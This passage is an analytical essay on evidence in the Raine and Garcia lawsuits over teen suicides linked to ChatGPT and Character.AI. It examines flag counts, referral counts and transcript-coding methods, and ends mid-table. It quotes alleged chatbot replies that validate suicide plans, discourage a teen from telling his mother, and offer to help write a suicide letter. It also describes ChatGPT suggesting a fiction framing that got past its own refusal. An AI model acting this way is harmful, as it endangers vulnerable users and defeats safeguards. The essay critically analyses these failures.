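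According to the complaint, OpenAI could also have analyzed whole conversations for signs such as growing isolation and farewells. The lawyers wrote that such an analysis "would have revealed" the danger, which suggests they had no evidence that OpenAI ran one on Adam's account. If the company did not, the plaintiffs can argue that it chose a method bound to miss gradual change. They would still have to show that whole-conversation analysis worked well enough at the time to use on hundreds of millions of people.

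The *First Amended Complaint* makes a related criticism of how OpenAI tested the chatbot. It cites OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5, a later model, in which GPT-4o was also tested on requests for self-harm instructions. GPT-4o scored 100% on single-question tests and 73.5% on conversations of several turns. The conversations may also have contained harder requests, so their length may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the perfect score was a poor guide to how GPT-4o would behave with someone who talked to it for hours.

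### What the scores prove about OpenAI's knowledge

It is unclear whether the figures came from OpenAI's own monitoring of Adam's chats. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems "tracked Adam's conversations in real-time," and *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) likewise introduced the figures as details of "OpenAI's moderation activity." But the lawyers filed the complaint before discovery had given them access to the company's records, and an export of a ChatGPT account does not include safety scores. OpenAI also offers its Moderation API to outside developers, who can submit any text and get scores back. The lawyers, or an expert working for them, may have run Adam's messages through it after he died.

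If so, the 377 flags show what OpenAI could have detected with a tool it already had, which is useful evidence that it could have done more. They do not show what its systems recorded while Adam was alive. ChatGPT may have used a different classifier or threshold internally, and OpenAI may have updated the public tool between his death and the lawsuit. The company could settle the matter by producing the original scores, with the time and classifier version for each.

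A score stored at the time would be stronger evidence. It would prove that OpenAI's software had assessed the message and that the company held the result, but not that any employee saw it. That may not matter much for negligence, because the jury can ask what a reasonably careful company would have done with the information in its own systems. Punitive damages are harder to win. In California, a plaintiff seeking them from a corporation must show by clear and convincing evidence that an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved in the misconduct, or knew of it and approved, and a stored score is weak evidence of what any of them knew.

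The distinction became more important in October 2025, when the family's lawyers amended the complaint. *News Alert* (2025), a summary released with the new version, describes a change in the legal theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct." The summary is openly promotional and calls the new evidence a "bombshell." To prove intent, the plaintiffs need to show what people at OpenAI decided, and flags on one teenager's account reveal little about that. Internal messages about how to handle such flags would be much better evidence.

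OpenAI disclosed part of its policy on the day the Raines sued. It said that its systems flagged threats to harm other people but that it was not then referring self-harm conversations to law enforcement, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025). Under that policy, even a score of 99% would not have led OpenAI to call the police about Adam. This helps the company answer a charge that it ignored the flags, since staff may never have seen them. It also helps the plaintiffs, because somebody at OpenAI must have decided what a self-harm flag would trigger.

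The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT never ended a conversation with Adam, although it refused his request for an image of a famous person. They point out that it also declines to reproduce copyrighted books. These refusals show that OpenAI could block some kinds of output automatically. Suicide is a harder case, because a refusal may leave a desperate person feeling dismissed, and clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether to end the conversation.

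Some evidence of knowledge does not depend on a classifier. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's saved memory recorded that Adam was 16 and that he had called the chatbot his "primary lifeline." If those notes are in the account, their wording is much easier to verify than a probability score. They also include his age, which a self-harm score would not show.

### What the mentions of suicide measure

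The original complaint counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, "six times more often than Adam himself." The arithmetic is right (1,275 / 213 = 5.99). The totals alone can't show that the chatbot kept bringing up suicide, as the comparison suggests.

ChatGPT usually writes much more than its users do. If Adam's messages averaged 15 words and the replies averaged 180, ChatGPT wrote 12 times as many words as he did. It would then have used the word "suicide" half as often as he did per thousand words, even though it used the word six times as often in total. These averages are invented, and the real ones could give the opposite result, but anyone with the transcripts could calculate them in minutes.

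Many of ChatGPT's mentions of suicide may also have been warnings. The American 988 crisis line is called the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, so a reply that recommends it by name adds one to the count. If ChatGPT named the line in 100 replies, those replies would account for at least 100 of the 1,275 mentions, or about 8%. They would account for more if they also used the word when expressing sympathy. A longer warning can therefore make the chatbot look worse by this measure.

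The count of Adam's mentions, by contrast, may be too low, because people in crisis often avoid the word "suicide." The amended complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT "I'm going to do it." A search for "suicide" would miss that message, which is one of the most alarming in the case. If he wrote many such messages, 213 understates how often he raised the subject, and the sixfold ratio is too high.

A fairer analysis would first record whether Adam or ChatGPT raised suicide in each conversation, then sort ChatGPT's later mentions into warnings, direct answers to his questions, and unprompted remarks. Fifty unprompted remarks about his death would be far worse for OpenAI than a thousand mentions of suicide in hotline messages. The complaint quotes replies that seem to be unprompted, but does not give a total.

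Word counts are easy to confuse with classifier flags, partly because the complaint presents both as things that OpenAI's systems tracked. Bloomberg Law reported that the monitoring system had "flagged" more than 200 mentions of suicide. The complaint counts 213 mentions and 377 flagged messages separately, and does not state that the system flagged the mentions, though some messages may be in both groups.

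### The rise between January and April

The amended complaint alleges that Adam's use rose from "a few dozen chats per day" in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, with a tenfold increase in "messages containing self-harm language." The *News Alert* gives the percentages behind that claim as 1.6% of chats in January, 11% in March and 17% in April.

"Tenfold" understates the increase if it refers to the number of messages. If "a few dozen" means 40, Adam had 0.64 chats a day containing self-harm language in January (1.6% of 40) and 51 a day in April (17% of 300), an increase of about 80-fold. The number of chats rose 7.5-fold, and the share containing such language rose 10.6-fold. Time magazine took the tenfold figure to refer to the share. That reading fits the percentages better than the amended complaint's wording does.

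The 80-fold increase depends on the assumed starting point. It would be about 133-fold if Adam had 24 chats a day in January and about 53-fold if he had 60. Whatever the starting point, it is useful to separate the rise in the total number of messages from the rise in the share about self-harm. A user who sends 7.5 times as many messages will send 7.5 times as many about self-harm even if his mood stays the same. The rise in the share is therefore better evidence that the content of the conversations changed.

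The next table compares these figures with the original complaint's weekly flags. The January estimates assume 40 chats a day.

| Month | Chats a day | Share with self-harm language | Such chats a day | Such chats a week | Flagged messages a week, original complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | 2 to 3 |
| January 2025 | 40 (assumed) | 1.6% | 0.64 | 4.5 | Not given |
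| March 2025 | 200 | 11% | 22 | 154 | Not given |
| April 2025 | 300 | 17% | 51 | 357 | Over 20 |

The two sets of figures are fairly close in winter but very far apart by April, when the newer figures imply 357 chats a week, compared with "over 20" flags. At 51 a day, there would have been 561 chats with self-harm language from April 1 until Adam's death on April 11, more than the 377 messages flagged in the whole seven months.

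Part of the confusion comes from the word "chat," which usually means a whole conversation in ChatGPT. Adam can't have held 300 separate conversations a day. The original complaint puts his use at 3.7 hours a day in March, which at 200 chats a day allows about 67 seconds for each, a plausible time to write a message and read the reply. Elsewhere the amended complaint refers to Adam sending more than 300 messages "in a single day" and exchanging more than 650 with ChatGPT, so a "chat" is probably one message and its reply.

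The lawyers may have counted a chat whenever either Adam or ChatGPT used self-harm language, which would explain the larger total. Adam's 213 mentions of suicide are too few to account for 561 chats, but ChatGPT's 1,275 could account for many of them. The 17% would then include chats in which the only self-harm language was ChatGPT's advice to call a hotline. The lawyers might instead have searched Adam's messages for a much longer list of words. The *News Alert* does not say which method they used.

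Alternatively, 300 may have been Adam's message count on his busiest day, not his daily average. This would lower the April total but would not by itself reconcile the two sets of figures. For 17% of his messages to produce only 20 flags a week, he would have had to send about 17 messages a day, fewer than in January. Whatever his daily average was, the *News Alert* must be using a broader definition of self-harm content than the classifier does.

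The original complaint's figures are also hard to reconcile. If the flags had climbed steadily from 2.5 to 20 a week over the nearly 19 weeks between December 1 and Adam's death, they would total about 210. To reach 377, the weekly number must have been well above 20 for part of that period, unless Adam had set off many flags before December. A chart of flags by week would show whether the rise was gradual or sudden, which matters for a claim about cumulative influence.

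The same chart would help test the amended complaint's explanation for the rise. The Raines attribute the rise to OpenAI's February 12, 2025 revision of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The revision left suicide and self-harm off a list of disallowed content, though Time notes that another passage still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The *News Alert* gives figures for January, March and April but not February, so its figures cannot show whether the rise began before or after the revision.

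The original complaint gives a third measure, that 67% of Adam's conversations "included mental health themes." Both this and the 17% could be true, because a conversation of a hundred messages may touch on anxiety in only two of them. The 67% would also include conversations about ordinary teenage worries. A lawyer who put both figures on the same chart would be comparing different things, since the 17% counts exchanges rather than conversations and covers a narrower subject.

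### The dispute over referrals to help

OpenAI, by contrast, counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT advised Adam to contact "crisis resources and trusted individuals," Claims Journal (2025) reported. The *Washington Post* found 74 warnings against suicide in account data that the family's lawyers shared with it, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own*.

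The *Post*'s count of 74 and OpenAI's count of "more than 100" may both be right. OpenAI's category includes advice to confide in someone Adam trusted, so a reply such as "Could you tell your brother?" would count even if it named no hotline. The *Post* may have left such replies out. One may also have counted a reply that gave a hotline number and suggested talking to a parent as one referral, and the other as two. Until OpenAI and the *Post* publish their lists, a jury can learn little from the difference about which count to trust.

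The *Post* also found that ChatGPT mentioned one method of suicide 243 times, more than three times the number of warnings. This comparison has the same weakness as the count of 1,275, because one long reply can contain several mentions, while a warning usually counts once. The original complaint lists 42 "discussions" of the same method, each of which may include many mentions. It would be more informative to know how many replies gave Adam practical information and how many of those also contained a warning.

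A total also doesn't show how many opportunities ChatGPT had to refer Adam to help. If it made 100 referrals, each in response to a different one of the 377 flagged messages, it referred him to help after 27% of them. With 74 referrals, the share would be 20%. By the *News Alert*'s broader measure, about 1,240 chats contained self-harm language in March and April alone, and 100 referrals would cover only 8% of those. These comparisons are rough because some referrals may have answered messages that neither measure picked up.

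The timing of ChatGPT's referrals matters more than the total. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions." It gave the example of ChatGPT correctly suggesting a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later giving an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. If Adam's referrals followed that pattern, most came early and few in his last weeks. The amended complaint goes further and alleges that ChatGPT often gave no warning at all, even in a first exchange.

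According to the Oman Observer, Adam's father, Matthew Raine, saw messages about helplines "again and again," particularly when his son asked for specific information. His account supports OpenAI's claim of many referrals. But if the helpline messages appeared mostly in response to such requests, ChatGPT may have failed to give them when Adam expressed despair without asking for anything.

The value of a referral can also depend on what ChatGPT wrote next. In one exchange described in the amended complaint, ChatGPT resisted a dangerous question and offered crisis resources, then answered the question after Adam replied that he was "building a character." OpenAI's count would presumably include this as a referral, although it delayed the answer by only one message. The Raines allege that ChatGPT had suggested the fictional excuse by offering to help if Adam was asking for a story.

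A count of the replies that encouraged Adam to confide in trusted people leaves out any reply that discouraged him from doing so, such as one telling him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to his mother for the time being. An analyst should count both kinds of reply and note their dates. Ten suggestions in January that he talk to his parents would not cancel out one reply in late March that advised him against it.

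The best measure would record, for every message in which Adam expressed suicidal thoughts, whether the reply referred him to help, whether it also gave him dangerous information, and whether ChatGPT reversed the advice within the next few turns. It would also report the results by week. Suppose ChatGPT had answered 18 of 20 such messages with a referral in January, and 30 of 561 in April. Referrals would have risen from 18 to 30, while the share of messages that received one fell from 90% to about 5%.

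## Tracing gradual influence in the Garcia and Raine conversations

A count of messages about suicide cannot show whether a chatbot influenced the user or only responded to him. That requires reading the conversations in order and recording what each reply did, using definitions that another reader can apply and check. The published excerpts from Raine and Garcia are too few and too selective for a full analysis, but they are enough to try the method and see what the public evidence cannot establish.

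### A method for reading a long transcript

The analyst starts a spreadsheet with one row for each turn, listing its date, time, conversation and author. For each theme that matters to the case, such as suicide, family or secrecy, the analyst notes who raised it first in the whole record and in each conversation. These can differ, since a user may be the first to mention suicide, in December, while the chatbot brings it up again in March after he has changed the subject.

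Readers then label each reply with one or more codes. The examples in this table are invented.

| Code | When to use it | Example | When not to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | The reply approves of a harmful belief or plan | "You're right to give up on people." | Sympathy with a feeling, such as "That sounds exhausting." |
| Special closeness | The reply presents the chatbot as closer to the user than people are | "I know you better than they do." | Ordinary friendliness |
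| Discouraging disclosure | The reply advises against telling someone, or gives reasons to wait | "Maybe keep this between us for now." | Helping the user decide whom to tell |
| Referral to help | The reply names a person or service to contact | "Could you call your aunt tonight?" | A vague wish that the user feels better |
| Help with plans | The reply gives practical assistance toward self-harm | An offer to draft a goodbye letter | General information about depression |

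Validation is the hardest code to apply because a good listener also acknowledges pain. Many replies sympathize with the user's feeling and also approve of the conclusion the user has drawn from it, so the written definitions need examples of replies that count as validation and replies that don't.

Readers should see each reply with the few turns before it, but without its date and in shuffled order. If they know that a reply came three days before a death, an ambiguous sentence will look more sinister. Shuffling also hides anything whose meaning builds up over months, such as a private joke or a promise. Readers can catch these in a second reading in the original order, as long as the analyst reports the two sets of results separately.

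Two people should code the replies independently and report how often they agreed. The obvious measure is misleading. Suppose they read 1,000 replies and each marks 60 as discouraging disclosure, but only 40 of those are the same replies. They agree on the 40 that both marked and the 920 that neither did, or 96% of the total. That sounds excellent, but most replies have nothing to do with disclosure, and two people who each marked 60 replies at random would agree about 88.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

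kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.65

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often accept 0.65, but of the 80 replies that at least one reader marked here, both readers marked only 40. The 96% figure doesn't show this, and an opposing lawyer would want to know it.

The last step is to compare early and late periods. The analyst should choose the dates that separate them before looking at the codes, because otherwise it is easy to put the boundary where the contrast is greatest. As with referrals to help, the number of messages that invite a given kind of reply can change over time, so the comparison should use the share of those messages that received it rather than the total number of such replies.

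### Adam Raine's conversations in order

The *First Amended Complaint* begins its account of Adam's conversations with ordinary homework questions. In September 2024 he asked ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry, the Hundred Years' War and Spanish verbs. He also asked about universities and whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medicine, and in October he used ChatGPT to study California's driving rules. The Raines allege that ChatGPT consistently praised his curiosity and offered to continue the conversation.

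In late fall he asked why he had no happiness and felt lonely and anxious. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings further. The Raines allege that it did not suggest a mental health professional. When he wrote that his dog and his grandmother had died and he felt nothing, it replied that numbness can be the brain's way of protecting itself.

In the fall, Adam also asked what philosophy matched his belief that life was meaningless. ChatGPT named absurdism and existential nihilism, added that people can still choose how to live, and asked what still mattered to him. He answered that he lived for his family, whom he loved and wanted to see happy. This exchange is a useful baseline for the later ones because ChatGPT's question led him to name a reason for living.

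Adam was the first to mention suicide in the quoted exchanges. In December he wrote that he never acted on intrusive thoughts but found it calming to know suicide was possible. ChatGPT told him he was not alone and that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch." The Raines say this reply pulled him deeper into hopelessness. A second reader could reasonably code it as sympathy, because some people have such thoughts without intending to act on them, and saying so can reduce shame. The more obvious fault is that the quoted reply includes no suggestion that he tell someone.

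The Raines allege that the conversations changed by January 2025, when ChatGPT began giving Adam information about methods. They say he repeatedly asked, ChatGPT answered, sometimes adding crisis resources, and he then asked for more. But the amended complaint quotes no exchange dated to January or February, so the public knows least about the months in which the alleged change took place. After December, the next dated exchange is from March 10, and the complaint gives ten dates in the last 33 days of his life.

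| Date in 2025 | Alleged content of the exchange | Possible codes |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Adam asks whether ChatGPT would call him suicidal. It says he is describing suicidal ideation, and that the part of him that hesitates "is worth listening to." | None of the five |
| March 21 | ChatGPT offers to help if he is writing fiction. It later gives crisis resources, then answers a dangerous question when he says he is building a character. | Referral; help with plans |
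| March 22 | After a suicide attempt, Adam says that only ChatGPT knows. It thanks him for trusting it. | Special closeness |
| March 24 | After another attempt, he says his mother did not notice his injury. ChatGPT replies, "You're not invisible to me." | Special closeness |
| March 27 | ChatGPT warns him that a further attempt has put him in danger and suggests medical attention. Hours later it advises him not to confide in his mother for now. | Referral; discouraging disclosure |
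| April 4 | He sends photographs of injuries. ChatGPT gives first-aid advice and later suggests medical attention. | Referral |
| April 6 and 7 | He describes his plans. ChatGPT praises them and says his timing "makes complete sense." | Validation |
| April 10 | He does not want his parents to blame themselves. ChatGPT tells him he does not "owe them survival" and offers to help write them a letter. | Validation; help with plans |
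| April 11 | In the final exchange, ChatGPT answers practical questions and describes his wish to die as a result of being "tired of being strong." | Help with plans; validation |

Replies urging help continue into April, so the excerpts do not show a simple change from good advice to bad. The Raines acknowledge that when Adam announced in March that he was about to kill himself, ChatGPT answered each message with a gentle suggestion to reach out. They object that it then kept talking. On March 27, the medical warning and the advice against confiding in his mother came only hours apart. An analyst who compared monthly averages or read only the worst replies would miss that.

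The date of the exchange about the letter also needs checking. The introductions to the original *Complaint* (2025) and the amended version put it five days before Adam's death, which would be April 6, but the detailed account in the amended complaint puts it in the early hours of April 10, the day before he died. If the later date is right, ChatGPT offered to help with a letter after the conversations in which it praised his plans, and the offer looks like a further escalation. If the earlier date is right, the offer came on the same day as the first of those conversations. The timestamps in the transcript would show which date is correct.

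The reply about how little Adam's brother knew him has no published date. In it, ChatGPT also wrote that it had seen everything and was "still your friend." If ChatGPT sent the reply in November, it was claiming special closeness before the first known mention of suicide. If it sent the reply in late March, similar replies were already common.

### Where Adam led and where ChatGPT did

Adam raised most of the dark subjects himself, including his loneliness, his suicidal thoughts and his attempts, and he repeatedly asked for information. ChatGPT's contributions mostly concerned what he should do next and whom he should involve.

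Adam's excuse that he was writing fiction is one example. On March 21 ChatGPT told him that if he was asking from "a writing or world-building angle," it could help make the details accurate, and that if he had personal reasons, it was "here for that too." He did not use this suggestion immediately. He said he was building a character only after ChatGPT had resisted his next question. This sequence supports the Raines' claim that he learned the excuse from ChatGPT, though a 16-year-old could easily have thought of it himself. ChatGPT had also already raised the possibility that he was asking for himself, so it is hard to argue that the story completely hid the danger.

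On March 24 Adam sent a photograph of an injury and asked whether anyone would notice it. The question could have expressed fear or hope. ChatGPT said that people might notice and told him how to hide the injury if he did not want attention. In his next quoted message, Adam said he had deliberately leaned toward his mother so that she would see the mark, which shows that he had wanted attention. ChatGPT agreed that her silence "really sucks" and told him it saw him. It could have pointed out that she might not have seen the mark and that he could tell her about it.

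The advice not to confide in her came three days later, and its context is less clear. The reply opens with "Yeah," as if agreeing with Adam, but the amended complaint only summarizes his side as an account of a difficult discussion with his mother. ChatGPT was going along with him if he had written that he never wanted to talk to her again, but it was turning him away from her if he had asked whether to try once more. A reader can't code the reply confidently without his message.

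Minutes afterward, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to. "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you," it wrote. It also offered to help him work out who might be safest to talk to, adding, "Or we can keep it just here, just us." The published quotation omits some words after the request, which could matter because there might be a good safety reason to put a dangerous object away. But Adam had explicitly said that he wanted someone to intervene, and the reply proposed that the chatbot be the first to know. This is the strongest published evidence that ChatGPT influenced him in a direction he was not already taking.

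### Sewell Setzer's conversations

Setzer's conversations are harder to put in order. He downloaded Character.AI on April 14, 2023, soon after turning 14, and died on February 28, 2024. Garcia says Setzer had a romantic and sexual relationship with one chatbot, CBS News reported. That chatbot was modeled on Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in *Game of Thrones*. Others played a teacher, a licensed therapist and another queen, Rhaenyra, whom he called his aunt.

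Fortune reported Garcia's allegation that "abusive and sexual interactions" took place over ten months. She said the sexual role-play with the Daenerys Character lasted weeks, possibly months. Both can be right, because the longer period covers all the Characters, but anyone tracing gradual influence needs to know which period is meant. A relationship that developed over ten months would have begun before most of the changes the family noticed in her son. One that lasted six weeks would have begun after he was already withdrawn, and perhaps after a therapist had seen him.

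His family can date many events in his life more precisely than the public can date his conversations. Garcia alleged that he had become withdrawn by May or June 2023, was having serious trouble at school by August and saw a therapist five times in November and December. On February 23, 2024, his parents took his phone, and he wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about "Dany" and would do anything to be with her again. In an undated entry, he wrote that both of them got "really depressed" and went "crazy" when they were apart.

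An exchange quoted by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida also has no date. Setzer called the world cruel and himself meaningless, but promised the Daenerys Character, "I'll keep living and trying to get back to you." The Character then asked him to stay loyal and to ignore the romantic interest of other women. That request fits Garcia's claim that the app separated her son from real people. But Setzer begins the excerpt with "I won't. Just for you," and then asks the Character not to hurt itself "either," so it had almost certainly asked him not to harm himself. If so, that plea was protective in one way, but it also made his reason for living depend on the Character.

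Garcia also alleged that after her son mentioned suicide, the Daenerys Character repeatedly brought it up. At one point it asked whether he had a plan, which a crisis counselor would also ask in order to judge the danger and get help. Setzer answered that he was considering something but did not know whether it would work. According to Garcia, the Character replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." On its face, the reply encourages him to continue, and it is harder to explain as romance than anything else published in the case.

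It is harder to tell who led a conversation when the user helped create the Character. In a September 2025 filing attached to Garcia's Senate testimony, the family's lawyers say that Setzer "created characters" that produced sexual exchanges and messages encouraging suicide. If he wrote the description of a Character as a possessive lover, he chose part of its manner before the first turn. The company's code and training still determined how the Character responded to a child who mentioned suicide. Setzer could also rewrite the Character's replies, so a reader has to confirm who wrote a line before coding it.

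### What "come home" could mean

Five days after his parents took his phone, Setzer found it and wrote to the Daenerys Character. He promised to come home to her, and the chatbot replied that he should do so "as soon as possible, my love." When he asked what she would think if he could come home right then, the Character answered, "... please do my sweet king." He shot himself moments later, according to the allegations that the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted for its May 2025 ruling.

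The exchange can be read as a conventional scene in which a queen misses her absent lover and asks him to return. Setzer had been away from the app for days, so "home" could have meant the conversation itself, and he had earlier treated getting back to her as a reason to stay alive. Neither of the Character's two replies mentions death.

The plaintiffs read "home" as the Character's world, which Setzer believed he could reach by dying. Tech Justice Law, which represented his parents, says the app repeatedly steered his conversations with the Character back to suicide and to "shifting" dimensions, a term some young people online use for moving one's awareness into a fictional world. His earlier contrast between "the world I'm in now" and being with her fits this reading. So does "right now," because he was already talking to her when he wrote it and must have meant something more than opening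 the app.

A third possibility is that Setzer was announcing his death while the software was continuing a love scene. This seems the most plausible reading of the published lines, given what he did next and how ordinary the replies are for a romantic Character. It does not clear the company, because if he had discussed suicide with the same Character, a well-designed system might have treated an ambiguous farewell as a reason to stop the story and ask what he meant. The company's records would be needed to establish whether the model still had access to any earlier discussion.

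Two missing pieces of the conversation could change the interpretation. The quoted exchange begins with "I promise," which sounds like an answer, so the Character may have introduced the word "home" in an earlier turn. In their filing, the lawyers also cite a message that Setzer sent the chatbot minutes before he died and call it "powerful evidence" of a causal link, but its words are blacked out in the public copy. If the message mentioned death directly, the romantic reading would be a much weaker account of what Setzer meant.

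Fiction creates this problem on both sides of a conversation. A boy playing a knight may write "I would die for you" as dialogue, as a confession or as both, and he may not be sure which he means. Evidence from outside the story helps. Setzer wrote about his feelings for the Character in his journal, in his own voice, and he tried to reach the app through his mother's Kindle and her work computer when he didn't have his phone. Those facts suggest that his attachment was real, whatever he believed about the Character.

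Asking the chatbot what it meant would only produce more generated text, so the relevant intentions are those of the people who designed it. Character Technologies described its personas as designed to "feel alive," according to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*, and Garcia alleged that many Characters insisted they were real people when users asked. The app has also displayed a notice that what Characters say is made up, which a jury would have to weigh against hundreds of replies written to make a user forget it.

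### Why replies can change over a long exchange

A model doesn't need a plan to write more intimate or more dangerous replies over time. Because it continues the whole block of text, not just the new message, the probability of a given reply can be written as:

P(reply | instructions, saved notes, earlier turns, new message)

The vertical bar means "given." A user may send the same message in December and March, but the earlier turns differ, so the likely reply can change even if the company hasn't changed the model.

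If the provider's hidden instructions take up 1,000 words and each exchange adds 200, the instructions make up half of the text after five exchanges and about 5% after 100. Their influence does not shrink in exact proportion, because developers train models to give such instructions priority. But the chatbot's earlier replies serve as examples of how it talks to this user. If it has claimed a special bond in twenty replies, claiming one again in the next is a natural continuation. Once the oldest turns no longer fit in the context window, an early disclosure of suicidal thoughts may drop out while the affectionate tone remains in the recent turns.

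According to the *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI turned saved memory on by default and Adam left it on. A note that he regarded ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline" could have made a warm, exclusive reply more likely even when he began with a homework question. The same note could have made the system more cautious, so whether memory is harmful depends on how the company trained the model to use such information.

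Training can also favor agreement. Developers often show people pairs of replies and adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. People tend to like replies that support them, so the model can learn to flatter. The Raines cite OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous." The admission concerned an update that OpenAI released in late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died, and soon withdrew. It shows that training can produce this fault, but it is not direct evidence about the version Adam used.

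A model's replies can get darker over time even if its tendency to agree stays constant, because the user's messages get darker. If a user writes that he is tired, an agreeable model generates a reply like "That sounds hard." If he later writes that his death is inevitable, the same model may generate a reply like "That feeling makes sense."

Another possible cause is that safeguards weaken in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged this problem on the day the Raines sued, in a post titled "Helping people when they need it most," according to Bloomberg Law. The post referred to "many messages over a long period of time," which could mean one very long conversation or months of shorter ones. The post does not establish that safeguards weakened in Adam's conversations, but it makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that such weakening is impossible.

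The company can also change the rules a chatbot follows. The Raines allege that in May 2024, before Adam started using ChatGPT, OpenAI adopted guidance that ChatGPT should give people discussing suicide a space to feel "heard and understood" and should not "change or quit the conversation." That might explain why it kept talking to him throughout, but not why its replies changed. The Raines blame a revision on February 12, 2025, for his increased use, but it came too late to explain the change in replies, which they date to January.

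A complete transcript could help separate these causes:

- If long conversations weakened the safeguards, the worst replies should cluster near the ends of long conversations, and ChatGPT should be more careful at the start of a new one.
- If saved memory was responsible, new conversations should already be intimate in their first few turns, and more so after the system saved a revealing note.
- A new model version or rule should produce a jump on a particular date, in short and long conversations alike.

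### Was the chatbot only following the user?

By reading the transcripts carefully, an analyst can establish the sequence of events, check whether certain replies became more frequent, and identify missed chances to intervene. A missed chance is a turn in which the user revealed that he was in danger or moved toward getting help, and the reply did not support him. The analyst can identify one without deciding what a better reply would have changed. These findings don't rule out the main rival explanation, which is that the user was getting worse for other reasons and the chatbot's replies grew darker because it matched his tone.

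Evidence in Raine supports that account. Adam wrote in April that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. He raised suicide before ChatGPT did, and many of ChatGPT's most disturbing replies were to messages that were just as disturbing. OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people without success, which could explain some of the hopelessness about his family.

The best test is to compare replies to messages that show similar levels of distress. One pair of readers, seeing only the user's messages, scores each from 1 for no distress to 5 for immediate danger. Another pair codes the replies. The next table uses invented figures for messages that scored 4.

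| | Early period | Late period |
|---|---|---|
| User messages that scored 4 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmful replies if the chatbot only followed the user | 2 (5%) | 10 (5%) |
| Harmful replies if its behavior also got worse | 2 (5%) | 60 (30%) |

Harmful replies increase in both cases, so a chart of the total would look bad for the company. Only in the second case did the chatbot respond worse to the same level of distress. The hidden context also matters here, since two messages with the same score may follow very different conversations. However, that context is part of the system the company designed.

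This test shows whether the chatbot changed. To see whether the user changed in response, the analyst must check what he wrote next. If replies discouraging disclosure came first and his messages about telling his family then became rarer, that order would support the claim of influence. If he had stopped mentioning his family weeks before the first such reply, it would support the rival account. The comparison works best message by message within a single conversation, because weekly totals can hide which side changed first. Even then, it can't establish influence the way an experiment could, because both sides may have been reacting to an argument at home that neither mentioned.

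Replies that go against what the user has just said he wants are especially informative. On March 27, Adam said he wanted someone to find the evidence and stop him. A chatbot that only matched his mood would presumably have supported that wish, but ChatGPT's reply went against it, so the exchange fits the rival account badly. ChatGPT's offer to help with a letter is weaker evidence that it was leading Adam. He had not asked for a letter in the quoted message, but he had told ChatGPT during an earlier crisis that he was going to write one.

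One or two such exchanges cannot establish a pattern over seven months. The lawyers had thousands of messages to choose from, and ChatGPT may have encouraged Adam to confide in his family on many other occasions. An analyst would need to find every message in which he considered telling someone and compare the replies. If ChatGPT encouraged him to do so in 45 of 50 replies, the March 27 reply was a terrible exception, but the Raines' allegation that it displaced his family would be much stronger if the count were only 10.

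In Garcia, nobody outside the case can run even a rough version of these tests. The request for loyalty and the alleged returns to the subject of suicide would count against the rival account, since the Character introduced them. But without dates, a reader cannot tell whether they came before Setzer withdrew from his friends and his team or months afterward. Because he used several Characters, his transcripts would allow a comparison that Raine's do not. If he wrote equally despairing messages to the teacher and to Daenerys in the same week, and only Daenerys returned to the subject of suicide, his mood alone could not explain the difference.

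## Comparing transcripts across later lawsuits

A single transcript can't show whether a harmful reply came from the chatbot's design or from something unusual about one user's conversations. If ChatGPT responded the same way to many people who had little in common, its design would be the more likely explanation. The 33 suits in the San Francisco proceeding could allow that comparison, but the public has seen only a few lines or a word count from most of the later cases, and the plaintiffs' side usually chose them.

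### What the public has seen

Some later suits are known mainly from press summaries. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California state court on June 11, 2026, over the suicide of her 24-year-old daughter, as Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* and CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported. The mother alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicidal thoughts and failed to intervene over 18 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

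A third suit concerns an Alabama woman who died in 2025. Dupré (2026), in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, reports the allegation that ChatGPT stoked her religious delusions. The title appears to quote a reply, with an ellipsis. The missing words might be trivial or might include advice to see a doctor, so even a damning quotation needs checking against the transcript.

Counts of messages are easier to verify. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* cites a suit in which ChatGPT answered 1,460 messages from a manic user in 48 hours, an average of about one every two minutes. OpenAI could have detected that rate without reading the messages, so the count is relevant to what the company could have noticed, whatever the replies contained.

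The table compares five later suits. All of them concern ChatGPT.

| User | Reported use | What the public has seen | What the plaintiffs say it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | From 2023 to July 2025 | Excerpts, mostly from his last conversation | ChatGPT encouraged his suicide for hours |
| Allan Brooks, 47 | About three weeks in May 2025 | Excerpts, and an outside researcher's analysis of the whole transcript | ChatGPT convinced him of a false discovery |
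| Manic user described by Wong | 1,460 messages in 48 hours | A message count | ChatGPT kept answering during a crisis |
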